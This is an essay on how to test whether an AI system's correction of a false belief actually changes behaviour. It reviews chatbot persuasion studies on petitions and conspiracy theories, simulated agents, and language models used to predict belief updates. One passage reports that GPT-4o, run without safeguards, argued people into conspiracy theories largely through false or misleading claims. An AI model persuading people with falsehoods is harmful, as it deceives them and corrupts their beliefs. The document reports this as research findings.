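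## AI persuasion: behaviour that changes without a corrected belief

Suppose the driver already knows that the bridge is open. She suspects it is the quicker way home, but she has taken the long road for years and never got round to changing. Her navigation system wrongly infers that she thinks the bridge is closed. It talks to her about the bridge for seven minutes instead of showing her a notice, mentions that it is open and asks if she would like to try it tomorrow. She takes the bridge the next day, as the system predicted, although she never held the false belief it attributed to her.

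A printed notice could also lead to this mistake, but it gives a driver who isn't wrong about the bridge little reason to change her route, while a system that can hold a conversation may give her several reasons.

### Signing a petition after talking to a chatbot

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured how much such conversations change what people do. They ran two preregistered experiments with 14,779 adults in the UK, who gave 17,950 responses. Participants exchanged messages with a language model that the researchers had instructed to persuade them to sign a real petition, on a subject such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform or the treatment of pigs. A control group talked to a model about a neutral subject, such as recycling or artificial sweeteners.

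People counted as having signed only if they submitted their name and email address on the petition's website. The persuasive conversations, which lasted about seven minutes, raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second. In the first experiment, people also donated about 8 pence more of their bonus to the organisation behind the petition.

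These studies tested persuasion rather than correction, and the researchers didn't attribute a particular false belief to anyone. But they asked people before and after the conversation how strongly they supported the petition. If people signed because the conversation had changed their attitudes, the versions that changed attitudes most should also have produced the most signatures.

The first experiment had 15 versions, combining five language models with three kinds of instructions. The second compared eight persuasion strategies. Participants also rated how much they had learned. The table shows the correlations between the averages for each version, with rough 95 per cent confidence intervals based on the number of versions:

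| Correlation between | First experiment (15 versions) | Second experiment (8 versions) |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on support and effect on signing | 0.05 (−0.47 to 0.55) | 0.18 (−0.60 to 0.79) |
| Learning and effect on support | 0.87 (0.65 to 0.96) | 0.85 (0.36 to 0.97) |
| Learning and effect on signing | −0.15 (−0.62 to 0.39) | −0.16 (−0.78 to 0.61) |

Thousands of people took part, but each correlation was calculated from only 15 or eight data points. The first row is therefore compatible with a moderately strong link between attitudes and signing. Hackenburg and colleagues report no evidence of a correlation, which is a weaker claim than saying there is none.

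The strategies in the second experiment also had similar effects on signing, from 16.2 to 23.7 points. With about 1,000 people per strategy, chance could shift each figure by up to three points either way. When most strategies work about equally well, it is hard to find anything that predicts which works best.

The results for learning are more convincing. In the first experiment, the intervals for support and signing don't overlap, so learning seems to have been more closely related to attitudes than to signatures. In the second, they overlap, but the pattern is the same.

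The first experiment also allows a comparison that doesn't depend on these correlations. Some models were instructed to give people information about the issue, and others got instructions drawn at random from a pool of 200. The models told to give information raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for the others. But they raised signing by about 12 percentage points, compared with 13 for the others.

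If the conversations affected signing only by changing support, dividing the effect on signing by the effect on support should give similar ratios for the information and the random instructions. The ratio is 60 points per standard deviation with the information and about 186 with the random instructions. A difference this large suggests that the conversations also affected signing in other ways, which would violate the exclusion condition that economists rely on in information experiments.

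These results don't show that the people who signed kept their old attitudes. Average support rose by 0.15 standard deviations in the second experiment, and some people may have signed because the model convinced them. Group averages can't show whether the people who changed their minds were also the people who signed.

### Signatures from people who already agreed

In exploratory analyses, Hackenburg and colleagues looked separately at people who already supported the petition, defined as rating their support above 5 on a seven-point scale. The effects on behaviour were concentrated among these supporters, and the effects on attitudes among everyone else. The researchers checked whether supporters' attitudes had changed less because their ratings were already near the top of the scale, and concluded that this didn't explain the pattern.

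They compare this to the difference between persuasion and mobilisation in politics. A campaigner who knocks on a supporter's door before an election wants to get him to the polling station, and doesn't need to change his opinion of the candidate. The driver who had meant to try the bridge for years is in a similar position to the supporter.

If a correction works by removing a false belief, the people who were most wrong should change their behaviour most. In the petition experiments, however, most of the change in behaviour came from the people whose minds least needed changing. This result should concern anyone who uses a chatbot to run a correction test.

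But someone who supports a petition can still hold a false belief that affects whether she signs it. She might have believed that petitions never achieve anything, and signed once the model told her about one that had. The researchers didn't measure beliefs like this, so some signatures may have come from unrecorded corrections.

Information about what an action achieves may well affect behaviour. In the final study of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a model instructed to use this kind of information was better than professional canvassers at raising real donations. But participants rated the model above the canvassers on all seven persuasive mechanisms the study measured, so its success can't be credited to the information alone.

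The petition results may also not apply to more demanding actions. Signing took about a minute, and participants were being paid to talk to the model. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that people would give a chatbot this much attention outside a paid survey, and they don't know whether similar conversations would affect decisions such as getting vaccinated. Persuading a driver to try a different road for one evening is probably more like getting a signature than changing a decision about vaccination.

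### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The petition experiments measured an action but no specific false belief. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, did nearly the reverse. They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo summarised the theory in a sentence. Participants then rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and only those who gave it 50 or above stayed in the study.

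Some participants then discussed the theory with the model, which had been given their reasons for believing it and told to argue against it. The others talked to the model about the American medical system, firefighters, or cats and dogs. The conversations lasted about eight minutes. In one study, belief fell 16.8 points more in the first group than in the second, and in another it fell 12.3 points more. In the first study, which followed up with participants, the effect was still there two months later.

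These figures come from the original analysis. *Science*, which published the paper, later issued an expression of concern. According to Phelan's summary, *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. A September 2026 correction in the study's public data record, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, reduces the number of participants from 2,190 to 2,094, but the average reduction in belief is still about 20 per cent. Brendan Nyhan, a researcher on the vaccine trial, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

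The control conversations, like the neutral ones in the study of psychology myths, show that the effect didn't come from just chatting with a machine. But a chat about firefighters doesn't press anyone to give up a conspiracy theory, so people might still have lowered their ratings because an articulate opponent kept disagreeing with them, whatever evidence it offered.

If pressure were enough, the model should also have lowered belief in theories that are true. In about 1 per cent of cases, people named one, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret programme of mind-control experiments. The model had instructions to argue against these theories too, but belief in them didn't fall detectably, and the effect differed significantly from the effect on the other theories. This counts against pressure as the explanation, but very few people named a true theory, and the estimate for them is extremely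 imprecise.

### Removing the evidence or the conversation

*Just the facts*, a follow-up with 1,297 people, tested the role of evidence more directly by comparing eight versions of the conversation. Belief still fell when people knew the model was trying to change their minds, when the model kept its explanations short, and when it offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade. The only version that didn't reduce belief was the one where the model tried to persuade people without counterevidence.

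If the groups were about the same size, each had roughly 160 people, enough to detect an effect close to the original in size but perhaps not a small one. A model that has to argue without evidence may also be less interesting to talk to, which could have contributed to the null result. The result is still good evidence that the facts mattered.

People might also have deferred to the model because they see machines as impartial. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, a preregistered experiment with 955 people, found that the conversations still reduced conspiracy beliefs when participants thought they were talking to a human.

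*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports two experiments that compared conversation with a chatbot to reading facts alone. One took place within days of the first assassination attempt on Donald Trump in 2024, and the other within days of the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in 2025. One group discussed their own theory about the event with a chatbot, another read a list of information, and a third had an irrelevant conversation. The list contained 15 facts with citations, according to New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*.

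The chatbot lowered belief by about 7 points more than the irrelevant conversation did in both experiments. It lowered belief by 5.6 points more than the list did for the theories about Trump, and by 6.5 points more for those about Kirk. The list therefore seems to have lowered belief by only about 1 point.

Facts could still be what changes people's minds, even though a list of them did so little. The list most likely failed to do more because it covered the event in general, while the chatbot responded to what each person had written. Someone who suspects a cover-up because of something odd in a video won't learn much from 15 facts that don't mention the video.

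But when little was known about an event, New Atlas reports, the chatbot also warned people against jumping to conclusions and encouraged them to question their own evidence. Some participants may have lowered their ratings because they became more cautious, without learning anything about what had happened. After a second attempt on Trump two months after the first, people who had talked to the chatbot had about half the odds of believing that the truth about it would be hidden. They hadn't discussed the second attempt, so greater caution would explain this well. A similar follow-up to the Kirk experiment was less conclusive.

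People can also change their minds because of false claims. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) is an earlier version of the paper on GPT-4o arguing both for and against conspiracy theories. It reports that the model became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories when told to use only accurate information. Without that instruction, false or misleading claims must therefore have accounted for much of its persuasive effect.

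In the study that used a version of GPT-4o without safeguards, people whom the model argued into a theory also thought they had learned more than those it argued out of one. They rated it 6.15 out of 10 for telling them things they hadn't heard before, compared with 5.14. Someone's report that she learned a lot from a conversation therefore doesn't show whether it corrected or misled her.

### Whether anyone acted differently

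The evidence that facts matter comes from ratings of belief. Costello, Pennycook and Rand measured behaviour only by asking people what they intended to do. After the conversations, people were more willing to ignore or unfollow social media accounts that promoted their theory, and to ignore or argue with people who believed it. Both effects were about 0.4 standard deviations. Intentions to join a protest in support of the theory did not fall significantly, perhaps because few people had planned to join one.

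Someone who says she will unfollow an account may forget or change her mind, and the researchers didn't check. They could have asked participants for permission to look a month later at which accounts they followed. Rand, Pennycook and Costello's list of their *Human-AI dialogue research* includes work on HPV vaccination and charitable giving, where medical records and donations could show what people did.

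The petition results are a reason not to assume that a person would act differently after a chatbot corrected her belief. The chatbot could also get her to act by means unrelated to the correction.

### A conversation that leaves out the fact

When a fluent conversational system delivers the correction, the test needs two comparison groups besides one that has no conversation or chats about firefighters. The first has an equally long and engaging conversation that encourages the same action but omits the corrective fact, and the second gets the fact alone.

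For the bridge, researchers could randomly assign drivers who take the long road to four groups of 100. Here is how many might cross the bridge the next day (the numbers are invented):

| | No conversation | Conversation encouraging the bridge route |
|---|---|---|
| Not told that the bridge is open | 10 | 30 |
| Told that the bridge is open | 25 | 50 |

The full conversation got 40 more drivers to cross than no contact at all, but 20 of them would have crossed after a conversation that never mentioned whether the bridge was open. The correction accounts for only the other 20, though an observer who compared the full conversation only with no contact would attribute all 40 to it.

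If a driver crosses after the full conversation and the observer knows nothing else about her, there is at least an 80 per cent chance (40 in 50) that she would not have crossed without it. The chance that she needed to hear the fact may be as low as 40 per cent (20 in 50). Only the second figure is relevant to whether she had been wrong about the bridge.

If the two conversations produce the same number of crossings, the result does not support the attribution, even if half the drivers switch. If the fact alone works as well as the conversation, researchers should use only the fact, because a short notice has fewer other ways to change behaviour. If the fact works only within a conversation, as in the assassination experiments, drivers may have ignored the notice or needed an answer to a doubt, such as why they had seen barriers last week.

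The conversation without the fact is hard to design. The comparison chatbot in *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* isn't a close enough match, because it wasn't meant to persuade anyone. In the driver's case, the chatbot has to encourage her to use the bridge just as warmly whether or not it tells her the fact.

Removing the fact can also make a conversation duller. The researchers can replace it with another true fact that is equally new to the driver but has no bearing on whether the bridge is open, such as who designed the bridge. They can then ask drivers in both groups how interesting the conversation was and how much they learned. If the ratings differ, the two conversations weren't a fair comparison.

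The researchers also need to read the transcripts, because the model may state the fact by mistake or imply it, for example by describing the traffic on the bridge that morning. The driver may ask directly whether the bridge is open. Refusing to answer might make her suspicious, so the researchers should decide in advance what the model will say and how to count her in the results.

A driver who interrupts with "But isn't it closed?" has stated her belief before anyone corrected it and without being asked about it, which gives the researchers evidence they can't get from her route. The system could encourage this by letting her explain why she takes the long road before it mentions the bridge, much as Costello, Pennycook and Rand had people write down their theories first. If she says she likes the river, the system should lower its estimate of the probability that she holds a false belief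 before it tries to correct one.

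## What simulated people can and cannot show

A driver who interrupts with "But isn't it closed?" gives her navigation system good evidence of what she believes, though she may still have been guessing. A simulated driver's belief is recorded in her code. Researchers can also try a method on thousands of simulated drivers before bothering any real ones.

### What a known belief lets researchers measure

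Simulated agents can show whether a method works when its assumptions hold. SENSEI, the assistant in the cooking game, assumes that players act sensibly on the rules as they understand them. Its simulated players did, because a planning program chose their moves. Player carelessness therefore couldn't explain why SENSEI missed a misconception or reported one that wasn't there. A method that does badly under these conditions is unlikely to do well with people.

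The record of true beliefs also shows which kind of mistake a method makes. *Fix the Mind, Not the Move* separately scores SENSEI's two steps, finding a rule that the player has wrong and predicting her version of it. When SENSEI flagged a rule she did have wrong, it predicted her version correctly at least 97 per cent of the time in each of the three domains. Its weakness was in finding the wrong rules, because when it flagged a rule she had right, it almost always attributed a mistake to her.

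The researchers also skipped the first step and gave the program the correct list of faulty rules. In the breakfast task, it then predicted the player's version correctly 87 per cent of the time, down from 97. The list included rules that SENSEI would have missed, and these were probably also harder to predict. Running the same check on people would require a complete list of what each person had wrong.

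Simulations can also show how errors grow when an agent has several false beliefs at once. In Overcooked, SENSEI found and correctly described about 83 per cent of misconceptions. If its chance of success were the same and independent for each misconception, it would fully diagnose a player with two 69 per cent of the time (0.83²) and a player with three 57 per cent of the time (0.83³).

Real errors may not be independent, because one misconception can hide the signs of another. The researchers trained the system on blended examples to help it handle such combinations. Without this training, recall fell from 0.83 to 0.69 in Overcooked, from 0.73 to 0.46 in Rover, and by even more in the breakfast task. Precision in the breakfast task rose to 0.95, so the system without this training missed misconceptions much more often than it reported ones that weren't there.

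The correction test is also harder to interpret when a person holds several false beliefs. Suppose a driver thinks that a bridge is closed and that it has a $20 toll, when it is open and free. If she learns only that it is open, she may stay on the long road to avoid the toll. An observer would see no change in her route, even though she had believed the bridge was closed. Researchers can count how often this happens with simulated drivers and find which corrections they would have to combine to see an effect.

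### A response that the designer wrote

A simulation can't show that its assumptions hold for people. A simulated driver takes the long road because her designer made her route depend on the belief that the bridge is closed. The real driver may not have a belief that definite. She may vaguely expect trouble on that side of town, or have no opinion until someone asks. Even if she does believe the bridge is closed, that may have nothing to do with her route. A simulation also can't show how the real driver will respond when she learns that the bridge is open.

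A simulated driver whose false belief is fixed in her code will keep taking the long road even after she receives a notice correcting it. An observer who counted this as a null result would lower the probability that she holds the belief, even though she was programmed to hold it.

To make a simulated driver respond to a notice, the designer has to add an update rule, such as the weighted average that economists use, in which w is the weight the driver gives the notice. Suppose she is 95 per cent sure that the bridge is closed, the notice puts the probability at zero, and she will cross if her estimate is below 30 per cent (invented numbers). If w is 0.8, her estimate falls to 19 per cent and she crosses, but if w is 0.2, it falls only to 76 per cent and she doesn't. If the designer chooses 0.8 and the simulated drivers cross as predicted, this confirms that the code works but provides no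 evidence about real drivers.

*Fix the Mind, Not the Move* represents a person's knowledge after advice as Update(K, u), where K is what she knew before and u is the advice, but it describes the update mechanism as unknown. It also notes that related methods typically rely on an update model specified by hand.

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) describes a planning task in which a language model has to give characters certain beliefs by moving objects and sending the characters in and out of rooms. The characters go wherever the model sends them and believe only what they observe. For example, to make Sally wrong about where an object is, the model can send her out and move it while she is away. Other goals require one character to be wrong about what another believes.

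Because a program tracks every character's beliefs, the researchers could compare two skills that are easy to confuse. In one version of each task, the model had to bring the beliefs about. In the other, it read a story in which the events had already happened and answered questions about what was true and who believed what. These are the results for the 440 tasks that involved false beliefs, leaving out two older models that failed almost all of the planning tasks:

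| Model | Answered every question correctly | Brought the beliefs about |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |

Three of the models could usually work out what characters believed but had much more trouble producing those beliefs. GPT-5 was about equally good at both, and was the only model that did better than a group of 40 people at producing beliefs. All the models and the people did worse when they had to produce more beliefs at once. The four models' success also varied more between settings, such as a hospital and a wedding, than people's did. The characters follow the same rule in every setting, so apart from chance, that variation must come from the models.

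These are useful findings about language models, but the task can't show how people respond to corrections. To correct Sally, the model only has to move the object while she is in the room, and this works every time. No character distrusts the model or forgets what she saw. Slater and colleagues point out that real people may not follow directions, which would make a plan's results harder to predict.

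### Pupils trained to make one mistake

In *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained language models to imitate algebra pupils with a particular misconception. They wrote a program that produces worked solutions to 16 types of linear equation, with or without each of 20 misconceptions. For example, one simulated pupil might multiply only the first term in a bracket and turn 3(2x + 4) into 6x + 4.

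It was hard to give a model just one misconception. Models trained on examples of a single mistake applied it too widely and started getting other problems wrong, including types to which the mistake doesn't apply. Mixing in correct examples mostly solved this, even with only one for every four faulty ones. A simulated pupil trained without correct examples would be a misleading test for a diagnostic program, because a real pupil with the same misconception might solve those other problems easily.

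The training examples also had to include the working. When the researchers trained the models only on wrong final answers, the models reproduced the intended mistake less than 30 per cent of the time, regardless of the number of examples. Teachers have the same difficulty when several faulty methods give the same answer, such as x = 17.

Liu and colleagues didn't test what happens when someone corrects a simulated pupil. Suppose a tutor tells it to multiply both terms in the bracket, and it does. The researchers had trained each model to solve at least 90 per cent of problems correctly before teaching it the misconception, so it may still have the correct method to fall back on, unlike a child who never understood brackets. The model may also comply just because its developers trained it to follow instructions.

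Researchers could train a simulated pupil to give up its mistake after one explanation, or after five. But they would have to get that number from real pupils. Otherwise, they would again be writing the response themselves.

### Language models in place of people

Perhaps nobody needs to write the update rule, because language models may have already learned how people respond to new information. They are trained on huge amounts of human writing, including many arguments in which somebody changed their mind.

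*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 391 people in the UK. Participants rated how far they agreed with a statement on a five-point scale, read three Reddit comments about it and rated it again. They did this for universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic.

Six language models then simulated each participant. Each model had to predict the person's second rating from her first rating, her familiarity with the subject, her demographic details, her answers to a short personality test and the comments she had read.

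The table shows each model's *mean absolute error*, the average distance between the predicted and real ratings. It also shows the average of people's ratings minus the model's, in which errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

| Model | Mean absolute error | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.64 | −0.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.68 | −0.06 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
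| Qwen3-32B | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.90 | 0.12 |

After a correction for running six tests, only Llama's average difference was statistically significant. GPT-5 Mini had the smallest average difference but the second-largest error, because it was often wrong about individuals in ways that cancelled out. A researcher estimating the average effect of a message might accept that, but it is no use for a navigation system that has to predict how one driver will respond.

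An error of 0.64 points is less impressive than it may sound, because the scale has only five points and many people didn't change their rating. A program that always predicted no change would be exactly right about the people who didn't change. Researchers should check that a model beats this rule before using it to simulate how people change their minds.

The models' ratings also changed more often than people's did, but by smaller amounts, and the models generally gave too many neutral answers and too few extreme ones. An observer who relied on them might expect a correction to shift most people slightly, when it actually leaves many unmoved and changes a few people's minds a great deal.

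The wording of the statement affected some models more than it affected people. After reading the comments, human participants lowered their support for a universal basic income by about the same amount whether the original statement was for it or against it (0.43 and 0.36 points). Gemini's simulated participants lowered theirs by 0.54 points when the statement was for a basic income and by about 0.05 when the statement was against one.

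Participants also ranked the three comments by how convincing they were, and the models' rankings barely correlated with theirs. This is partly because people disagreed with each other about which comments were convincing, so even a good model of the average person would have done poorly. The models may have lowered the correlation further by giving different simulated people much the same rankings.

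The most important result for the correction test is that the models needed each person's real first rating to predict the second accurately. When they had to estimate the first rating from the person's other details, they got the spread of opinions wrong, and all six models' predictions of the second ratings then differed significantly from people's actual ratings. Pohl and colleagues also tested some of the models without demographic and personality details, and removing these made no consistent difference to how well those models did.

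The attribution is supposed to supply the first rating. If a system wrongly infers that the driver thinks the bridge is closed and gives that belief to a language model, the model will simulate how someone with that belief would respond, rather than how the driver would. If the system already had a reliable record of what she believes, it wouldn't need a correction test.

The experiment measured people's opinions, partly about values, but not their actions. The comments were arguments, some of which may have contained false information, so people had no single fact to accept or reject. The models might respond more accurately to a plain factual correction. But the comments were already public and may have been in the models' training data, perhaps with people's reactions to them, so the models might do worse with a new message.

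### Predicting which argument will work

Another study used people who had said publicly that an argument changed their mind. On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion with their reasons and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's view, the poster marks it with the Greek letter delta. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, collected 3,016 pairs of replies, pairing a reply that had earned a delta with one to the same post that hadn't. Eight language models read each post with one reply at a time and judged whether that reply would change the poster's view.

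They were wrong 41 to 46 per cent of the time. As half of the replies had succeeded, tossing a coin would be wrong 50 per cent of the time. The researchers measured agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The best model, GPT-5.5, agreed with the posters about 59 per cent of the time. Chance agreement here is 50 per cent, so GPT-5.5's kappa is 0.09 / 0.5, or about 0.18. The lowest kappa was 0.08.

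In this study, the models were given the poster's starting opinion in her own words, and they still did little better than chance. So knowing someone's starting opinion seems necessary for simulating her response, but it isn't enough to predict which argument will persuade her. But the models had no other information about the posters. Some of the "unsuccessful" replies may also have helped change a poster's mind later in the discussion, in which case a few of the models' errors were correct answers.

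Their mistakes also depended on the role the prompt gave them. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite played the poster, 38 per cent of its judgements wrongly predicted a change of mind, and 8 per cent missed a real one. When it judged the same replies as an outside observer, the figures were nearly reversed, at 9 and 38 per cent. All eight models were harder to persuade as observers. A researcher who used only one of these prompts could easily mistake its effect for a fact about how stubborn people are.

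The models agreed with one another much more than they agreed with the posters. Agreement among several models is therefore weak evidence that a prediction is right, as it is among human observers who share the same assumptions. The models tended to favour replies that stayed close to the wording of the original post, while posters were more often persuaded by replies that introduced something new. Chen and colleagues also found that people responded better than models to replies that relied only on emotion, but such replies made up 1 per cent of the total.

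### What people would think if they knew more

Long before language models existed, political scientists used two methods to predict what the public would think about policies if it knew more about politics.

The first is statistical. Ahlstrom-Vij (2022), in *The case for modelled democracy*, describes the version that the political scientist Scott Althaus used:

1. Ask a sample of people for their political preferences and demographic details, and test their political knowledge.
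2. Use these answers to estimate how the probability of supporting a policy depends on knowledge and demographics.
3. For each person, raise the knowledge score to the maximum, leave everything else the same and calculate the new probability.
4. Average the new probabilities to estimate what an informed public would think.

Ahlstrom-Vij applies this to a survey of 2,194 people in Britain, who answered six knowledge questions and said how they had voted in the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. Support for remaining was 49.4 per cent in the survey and 54.5 per cent in the estimate for a fully informed public. In Althaus's work on American opinion, the average change was 12.8 percentage points for individuals but 6.5 for the public as a whole, because some individual changes cancelled each other out.

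The second method is to inform people. In a *deliberative poll*, a representative sample spends a few days learning about and discussing an issue, and researchers measure their opinions afterwards. Sturgis (2003), in *Knowledge and collective preferences*, compared the two methods on the same respondents and found they gave broadly similar estimates. Both indicated that knowledge strongly affects individuals' preferences. The overall effect on public opinion was usually modest, but it was substantial on a significant minority of issues.

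This result is better than the language models', but the methods estimated public opinion, which is easier to estimate than one person's response. As with GPT-5 Mini, an estimate can be right on average but wrong about many individuals. Two methods can also agree because they make the same mistake.

The statistical method assumes that a person who learned more would come to think like similar people who already know more. It would predict that the driver will cross the bridge once she knows it is open, because most drivers of her age and income who know this do cross. But those drivers may know it is open because they like using the bridge, and telling her it is open won't give her that preference.

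The opinions of deliberative poll participants aren't a perfect standard either. Ahlstrom-Vij cites Althaus's argument that a few days aren't enough to acquire the background knowledge and habits of thought of a well-informed person. Participants also meet people they would normally never talk to. Luskin and Mohanty, in *How Deliberation Changes Policy Attitudes*, use a 2009 poll with participants from all 27 countries then in the European Union to ask whether opinions change because people learn more or because they encounter unfamiliar people and arguments. If these encounters are partly responsible, a deliberative poll is another fat-handed intervention, whose effect isn't due to information alone.

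### Choosing a correction before sending it

Simulation is most useful before the correction test, for choosing a correction. Pohl and colleagues mention cheap early tests of hypotheses as one attraction of simulating people. In a correction test, the hypotheses are the rival explanations of what someone does, and the best correction is the one for which those explanations predict the most different responses.

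A driver might take the long road because she thinks the bridge is closed, because she thinks the bridge route is slow, or because she likes the view. Researchers can write a simulated driver for each explanation, vary details such as how much she minds being late, and count how many cross the bridge after each of three messages. The table shows invented numbers for the share who cross. The last column is the probability that a driver who crosses had thought the bridge was closed, if all three explanations were equally likely beforehand.

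| Message | Thinks it is closed | Thinks it is slow | Likes the view | Probability of "closed" if she crosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The bridge is open" | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.82 |
| "The bridge route takes 20 minutes" | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| "Free coffee if you cross the bridge" | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.31 |

The coffee gets the most drivers across the bridge but shows almost nothing about why they were avoiding it. The journey time separates drivers who thought the bridge was closed or slow from those who like the view, but it can't separate the first two groups from each other because it also implies that the bridge is open. The first message is the best test of the attribution.

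The designer still had to invent an update rule to get these numbers, so the researchers should repeat the simulation with other rules. For example, if drivers who are wrong about the bridge were half as likely to cross after either of the first two messages as the table assumes, the probabilities in the last column would be 0.78 for the first message and 0.43 for the second, so the first would still be better. If the best message changed with the update rule, the researchers would need to find out how people respond before choosing a message.

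Simulation is much less reliable for choosing the notice's wording than for producing the table. The table depends mainly on what follows from each explanation, which a program can work out. The language models did badly on questions like which notice drivers would find more convincing, so researchers should test different versions on a small number of real drivers.

Researchers can then run the test on people, with a control group and predictions written in advance. The results will also give them a more realistic value for w, the weight that drivers give to the notice. A simulation using that value will fit those drivers because the value came from their data, so researchers need to check it on drivers who haven't yet had the notice.
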